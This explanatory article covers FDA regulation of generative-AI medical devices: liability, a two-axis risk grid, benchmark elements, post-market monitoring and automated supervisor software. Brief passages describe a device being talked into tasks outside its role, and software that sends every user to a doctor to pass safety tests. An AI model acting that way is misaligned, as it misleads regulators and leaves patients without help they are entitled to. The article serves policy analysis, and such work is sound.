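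Hospitals had taken a similar position in December 2025, when the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* urged the agency to develop standards for how vendors and developers measure performance after installation. Hospitals say they have trouble finding flaws in "black box" systems, according to Bettelheim. A single hospital may also see too few cases to notice a problem, while a maker can compare results from hundreds of hospitals.

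Device makers oppose adding many new duties to the ones they already have. AdvaMed, their main trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating these devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. In an earlier round of comments, reported in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, AdvaMed argued that makers' existing quality systems provide the right structure. A maker that must already investigate complaints and correct faults might gain little from a second set of procedures.

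In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA's assessment of risk should reflect whether a human reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and how qualified that person is. It argues that a tool that raises a topic for the next appointment is much less risky than one that tells a patient to change a medicine now. It also warns that sharp lines between risk categories would encourage makers to design around the lines instead of the actual risk.

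A competent reviewer can reduce risk, as the Chamber says. But if the FDA requires less of a maker because a clinician will check the output, the maker should have to show how many errors clinicians catch. Otherwise, an unproven check would reduce what the FDA requires of the maker before the sale and also shift blame to the clinician afterward.

Makers also argue, fairly, that they don't fully control how their software is used. Hospitals choose the settings, train the staff and connect the software to their records. If a hospital raises an alarm's threshold without telling its nurses, the maker may have no way to know. Providers have a stronger case for holding makers responsible for the model than for how hospitals set it up and use it.

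The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of responsibility. The FDA can require a maker to test, monitor and fix its product, but it can't decide who compensates a patient. In late October, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to answer for harmful errors by tools they require physicians to use.

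### Do clinicians take the blame without having control?

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. The person protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The charge fits some arrangements well. For example, a hospital may require its nurses to use an insulin program that doesn't display the weight used to calculate each dose. The nurse didn't choose the program and can't see an error in the weight, but is the last person to approve the dose. The AMA raises a similar problem for physicians, who may get a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and be unable to verify it.

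It fits much less well when a surgeon has a week to consider a recommendation, can examine the patient and is free to ignore the software. Review can also help, as in the knee-scan experiment, where clinicians usually gave the right answer even when the AI was wrong. A law that freed clinicians from all responsibility would weaken one of their reasons to keep checking the AI's answers.

There is little evidence on how often clinicians pay damages for a program's mistakes. The mock-jury results show that software can add to the blame a radiologist gets, and the Alabama case shows that a contract can help a developer avoid blame, but neither shows that clinicians usually lose in court. A nurse's employer or an insurer would normally pay the damages, though the nurse could still face a licensing complaint and the distress of a lawsuit.

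The AMA's proposed shield depends heavily on the words "as intended." If a maker's instructions require the clinician to verify every dose, a doctor who approves one without checking arguably hasn't used the program as intended, and the shield would fail in the case that worries doctors. If courts read the words loosely, the shield could protect a doctor who had plenty of time to check the dose and didn't. Lawmakers could avoid both results by making the shield depend on whether the clinician could see the relevant information, had time to consider it and was free to refuse.

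They could also ask who could have prevented the error most easily. A nurse who spends two minutes checking each of 30 doses uses an hour of every shift. A maker can program the software once to compare each new weight with the last one, and a hospital can insist on that feature before buying. If the software had the feature and the nurse dismissed its warning without looking at the patient, the nurse would bear more of the responsibility.

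To settle such a case fairly, a court needs to know what was on the screen when the nurse approved the dose. A hospital can require the maker to record this and the software version, and can refuse an indemnification clause that would make the hospital pay for the maker's own mistakes.

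## How might the FDA regulate generative AI that acts with less supervision?

The FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026 covers medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. It contains 26 questions for the public, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and it leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

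Generative AI devices are hard to test because users can say anything to them. An ordinary insulin calculator has a few boxes for numbers, and its maker can try plausible and implausible entries in each. A patient can tell a chatbot about a glucose reading, a stomach bug and a missed dose in one message, and might get a different answer if she sent the same message again. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the device may also change when someone updates its model, its instructions or the way it looks up information.

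The FDA has few products to learn from so far. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, counts UpDoc as an early example but describes it as a conversation built around a fixed dosing protocol.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA is considering a grid with two axes. The first is what the software does and how independently it does it. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis has four positions, illustrated here with invented software for a woman on basal (long-acting) insulin:

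| Position | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Shows that her morning glucose averaged 150 mg/dl this week |
| Action-directing information | Tells her to take 22 units tonight instead of 20 |
| Action under clinician supervision | Changes her prescription while a clinician supervises |
| Fully autonomous action | Changes her prescription by itself |

The second axis runs from limited to severe. Innolitics and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describe the FDA's own examples:

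| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | How to adjust basal insulin, or whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

Bad advice about a rash cream usually prolongs the itching by a few days, but bad advice about insulin could leave a patient unconscious by morning. The risk also varies among the actions software might take. When software prescribes for strep throat, a test has already settled the diagnosis, though the software could still overlook an allergy. Giving clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke is riskier, because they can save a patient whose stroke came from a clot but kill one whose stroke came from bleeding.

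*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. On this reading, software that acts with less oversight is riskier because people are less likely to stop its errors.

The safety benefit of supervision depends on how many errors the clinician stops. Suppose software starts the wrong treatment for 10 patients in 1,000. If supervising clinicians stop eight of those treatments, two patients are harmed, but if they stop only two, eight are harmed, which is close to the 10 who would be harmed without supervision. The label "supervised" also doesn't show whether the clinician approves each prescription, watches the software and can stop it, or reviews prescriptions a week later. The FDA would need to distinguish between these arrangements for the third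 position to be useful.

### Why "talk to your doctor" doesn't help

The FDA is considering judging outputs by their substance, which could keep a company from moving its product to a safer position just by changing the wording. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should." Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

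Suppose the app shows the woman the message, "People with your readings usually need 22 units. Talk to your doctor." It's nine in the evening, her clinic is closed and her insulin is due at ten. She now has a number and a reason to use it, and she has to decide whether to take that dose before she can talk to her doctor.

A conversation with generative AI can become more directive as it goes on. A patient might first ask what basal insulin does and, six messages later, ask how much to take tonight. The FDA is considering assessing such software over realistic conversations, because testing each question separately could miss that change.

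Software that decides when someone needs urgent care can miss people who need it or send people who don't. Among 1,000 people with chest pain, 20 of whom are having a heart attack, one app might send 900 to the emergency department, including all 20. Another might send 150, including 18 of the 20. The first app misses nobody but sends 880 people who didn't need to go, which the FDA also counts as a possible harm. Unnecessary visits could cause anxiety and use up scarce care, and people who have made them may stay home the next time the app tells them to go.

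### Can the user check the answer?

The same output might be riskier for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist, because patients and generalists are less able to notice a mistake. The FDA is also considering placing software that measures something or processes a signal higher on the consequences axis, since users often can't verify the result. For example, a heart-rhythm reading doesn't include a recommendation, but a patient can't tell if it's wrong.

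According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that the reasoning resembles criterion 4 for non-device decision support. But the two tests can give different results. Software that recommends a treatment to a patient can't be non-device decision support, even if it ranks low on the grid, as advice about poison ivy does.

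A developer can't use the grid to determine whether its product is a device. Covington also points out that the FDA hasn't yet matched positions on the grid to device classes I, II and III, or said how much evidence each position would require.

### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA proposes to judge these devices partly by their competence. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported the idea. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test a doctor on every future patient, so they test knowledge and skills, watch the doctor in supervised practice, and continue with periodic checks. For a device, the equivalents would be benchmarking, clinical confirmation and monitoring after release.

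Benchmarking would consist of many tests without patients. The maker would test the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that other companies adapt for their own products. Testing the product matters because the same model can behave differently depending on a company's instructions, safeguards and screen design.

Innolitics lists the ten elements the FDA might test:

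| Group | Element | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Does it send people for urgent care too late, or too often? |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Can a user talk it into tasks it wasn't built for? |
| Safety | Uncertainty and clinical deferral | Does it admit doubt and refer the case to a clinician? |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Does it know current guidelines and drug interactions? |
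| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions before settling on an answer? |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Does it get doses and unit conversions right? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can the user understand it, and does it encourage overreliance? |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Does it give the same advice when someone rephrases the question? |
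| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Does it work for people with different accents or reading levels? |
| Agentic competence | Planning and acting | Does it notice a failed step and stop for a human? |

A maker would use only the elements that suit its product. The last element applies only to agentic software, which carries out tasks in several steps.

Under clinical deferral, false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure. A device could therefore fail for stating an answer too firmly, even if the answer was right. Refusing too often also counts as a failure, under the element on staying within the device's role. Without that rule, a maker could pass many safety tests with software that responds to every question by sending the user to a doctor.

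The calculation tests cover doses based on weight and kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values. A tester could give the software the woman's weight as 154 kilograms when her last three visits recorded about 70. The software should fail if it simply multiplies 154 by 0.2, even though the arithmetic is correct. This is better than checking whether a dosing formula works, because it tests the error that reaches patients.

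Automation bias falls under communication, along with coercive language. A benchmark can score whether the software sounds overconfident, but like other standalone tests, it can't measure how many nurses would accept the wrong dose. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA acknowledges that it may sometimes be right to evaluate the human and the AI together.

Agentic software should pause for a human before it does something irreversible. Suppose a program takes ten steps to read a patient's glucose record, check her kidney tests, choose a new dose, and send the prescription to a pharmacy. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 82% of the time. A checkpoint before the prescription goes out gives a clinician a chance to catch errors in the other 18% of cases. But the clinician sees only the final prescription, not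 the work that led to it, so the checkpoint would be more useful if it showed what the program had found at each step.

### Can makers trust the test scores?

A foundation model may have seen a published test's questions and answers during training, so a high score could reflect memory rather than ability. The FDA mentions this problem, along with tests that have become too easy and tests whose cases don't resemble real patients. One remedy it raises is for independent organizations to keep test cases secret and run part of the assessment themselves.

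Testing also requires grading thousands of free-text answers. The FDA wants graders who are independent of both the device maker and the company that developed the model. Innolitics highlights a sentence that would hold language-model graders to the same standard, and concludes that the FDA would accept them under certain conditions. Using them would make testing much cheaper, but the choice of grader would be important because a model that makes the same mistakes as the device would mark them as correct.

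Lenz thinks this approach is less new than its vocabulary suggests, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation," which device makers already do. Lenz mainly criticizes the FDA for not discussing how makers should write the design requirements that the pass marks come from. A maker that hasn't specified what a good answer to an open-ended question looks like has no sound basis for deciding that 90% good answers is enough.

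### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not predict what happens in a clinic, so the FDA lists five ways to check, roughly in order of rigor:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the device on information from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs during real care, but its outputs stay hidden and don't affect anyone.
3. **Standardized patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients.
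4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
5. **A prospective study.** The maker follows patients as they receive care, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The FDA suggests that a device "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case." That is sensible for software that gives advice about poison ivy. But when a clinician supervises the software, shadow deployment and adjudication can't show whether the supervision works. In shadow deployment, the clinician never sees the output, so can't accept or reject it. Adjudicators see the output, but their job is to look for errors and they have time to do it, unlike a nurse at the end of a shift. A maker that relies on clinicians to catch errors should have to use a method in which ordinary clinicians make the decision.

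The FDA also asks for advice on how large these studies should be, which is still unsettled. If a device makes no dangerous errors in 300 conversations, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about one in 100. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous error.

It also asks what the device should be compared with. The options include the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician. If the panel would get 95% of cases right and the median clinician 75%, a device that gets 80% right would meet the median standard but not the panel standard. Wilson Sonsini reports a third option, the care a patient would probably get without the device, which could be a delayed specialist appointment or no care. Software that is worse than a diabetes specialist could still help someone who would otherwise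 wait four months for one. But if the FDA accepted that comparison widely, people with poor access to doctors could end up with the least accurate software.

### Is judging competence a job for the states?

States license clinicians, so comparing AI with doctors could lead a critic to object that an FDA test of "competence" intrudes on the states' role. Innolitics notes that the FDA's paper even cites a proposal in JAMA for licensing AI.

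The reply is that the FDA would be testing a product for a stated use, as it already does with other devices. Arnold & Porter describes the comparison to doctors as an inspiration that the FDA would adapt to device law. Passing would allow a device to be marketed, but not to prescribe in a state that reserves prescribing for licensed people. Utah had to relax its own rules before its pilot could begin.

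This reply works well when a licensed clinician makes the final decision. It's less convincing for fully autonomous software, because no licensed person exercises judgment and a state would have to decide whether to allow the software to act. Most states couldn't repeat the FDA's tests, so they would probably rely on the FDA's results, and the federal test would in practice become something like a license.

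The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" for a different reason, arguing that it implies a general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, and report where the device is unreliable. This would also be clearer for clinicians. A doctor who can explain how kidney disease affects a dose can almost certainly convert pounds to kilograms, but software that does the first task well is less certain to do the second.

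### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once patients are using it. For this monitoring, the maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes, and watch for drift, such as a change in the kinds of patients using the device. Independent clinicians could also review samples of real conversations.

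Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and can't reveal failures nobody thought to look for. Innolitics would benefit from the change, since it sells help with this kind of testing, but its argument about versions is good. If the model changes every few months, the results of a two-year trial apply to a version nobody uses anymore.

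The trade would also let some errors reach patients before the maker found them. And the FDA might not be able to make companies do the monitoring they agreed to. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority, while the ideas about testing before sale appear to fit existing processes. If the FDA relaxed the evidence it wants before sale without getting that authority, it would give up a protection for patients and be unable to enforce the monitoring meant to replace it.

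The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after a product goes on sale to settle some remaining questions about its effectiveness. But in Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data.

### How much can a sample catch?

Clinicians can review only a small share of conversations. Suppose software holds 10,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 20 of them. If clinicians review a random 100, they have about an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20. If they review 1,000, the chance rises to 88%, but the reviews take 50 hours a month at three minutes each, and clinicians still have to recognize the dangerous advice.

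The FDA asks whether automated supervisors, software that monitors the device, could help. A supervisor could screen all 10,000 conversations. If it flagged 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, clinicians would get about 218 conversations to check, 18 of them dangerous. Checking these would be a much better use of their time than checking a random sample.

It is hard to know whether the supervisor works, which the FDA also asks about. Innolitics has proposed that engineers and radiologists audit a language model's grading and require acceptance rates above 95%. An overall score like that isn't enough for rare dangers, because in this example a supervisor that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time. The maker would need to plant dangerous conversations in a test copy, preferably including mistakes the device has actually made, and count how many the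 supervisor finds.

Someone must also be able to act on a warning. A monthly report won't help a patient who is about to inject the wrong dose, so the supervisor would have to block the most serious outputs immediately. Like other hard limits, this block would need a quick override for when the supervisor is wrong.

### When another company changes the model

Many makers of medical AI will build on a foundation model they don't control. The supplier may update the model to write better poetry or refuse fewer requests, and a diabetes app that uses it could start giving softer warnings about low glucose the same day, even though the app's maker changed nothing.

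A predetermined change control plan is poorly suited to changes made by another company, because the maker can't easily list them in advance. The FDA is considering requirements ranging from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. It also asks how makers should detect such changes.

The most direct solution is a contract in which the maker insists on advance notice and on staying with a fixed version until it has tested the new one. Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a set of test cases every night. This should catch a large change quickly but could miss a small one. If the device usually gets 190 of 200 cases right and gets 186 right one night, the drop could easily be chance, because its answers vary from run to run. For the few failures that could kill someone, the maker should check each case as well as the total.

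The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary master file for foundation models. The supplier would give the agency confidential information about how it built the model, where the training data came from, how the model fails in health care, and what notice of updates the supplier will give. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. Filing wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, and the maker would still have to show that its device is safe.

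A file like this would save several device makers from each having to seek the same information. But the FDA recognizes that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose anything, and medical devices may be a small part of their business. The information would also go only to the FDA, so the list of known failures might never reach the device maker or the clinician who is supposed to catch them. Suppliers could reasonably keep their training methods secret while sharing failures and update dates with the companies that depend on them.

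### What the comments asked for

Patients, providers and device companies all contributed to the more than 500 comments, according to RAPS and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The requests from physicians and hospitals for more accountability from developers point toward more duties for makers after a sale.

Device makers have resisted that. In an earlier round of comments in 2025, their trade group AdvaMed called for monitoring based on risk and said there was "no one-size-fits all approach," MedTech Dive reported. The FDA could accommodate this by requiring more monitoring for software that advises on insulin than for software that advises on poison ivy. But in exchange for selling a device with less evidence, a company would still have to accept more monitoring than it does now.

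The Chamber, a business group, calls the two axes a "meaningful conceptual advance" but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would put the same device in the same place on the grid. It accepts that "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive, but says makers also need to know what would. It wants the grid to guide testing and monitoring without becoming a new way to classify devices.

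The Chamber disagrees with the direction the FDA is considering on patients, arguing that software shouldn't count as riskier simply because a patient uses it. It has a point, because patients sometimes know things clinicians don't. The woman who was about to get 31 units knew that she didn't weigh 154 kilograms. But she could have caught the mistake only if the app showed her the weight, and she couldn't have caught a wrong rule for adjusting the dose. The FDA could ask makers to test which errors patients notice, which would be fairer than assuming that patient use does or doesn't add risk.

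Reuter reports that in early November the FDA was still planning to develop a policy. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or several years away. Until then, the first few clearances could set the standard that later companies follow, as happened with change control plans. Those clearances will be a useful guide only if the FDA's public summaries include how the maker tested the device, what the device may do without approval, and how many of its errors the supervising clinicians caught.
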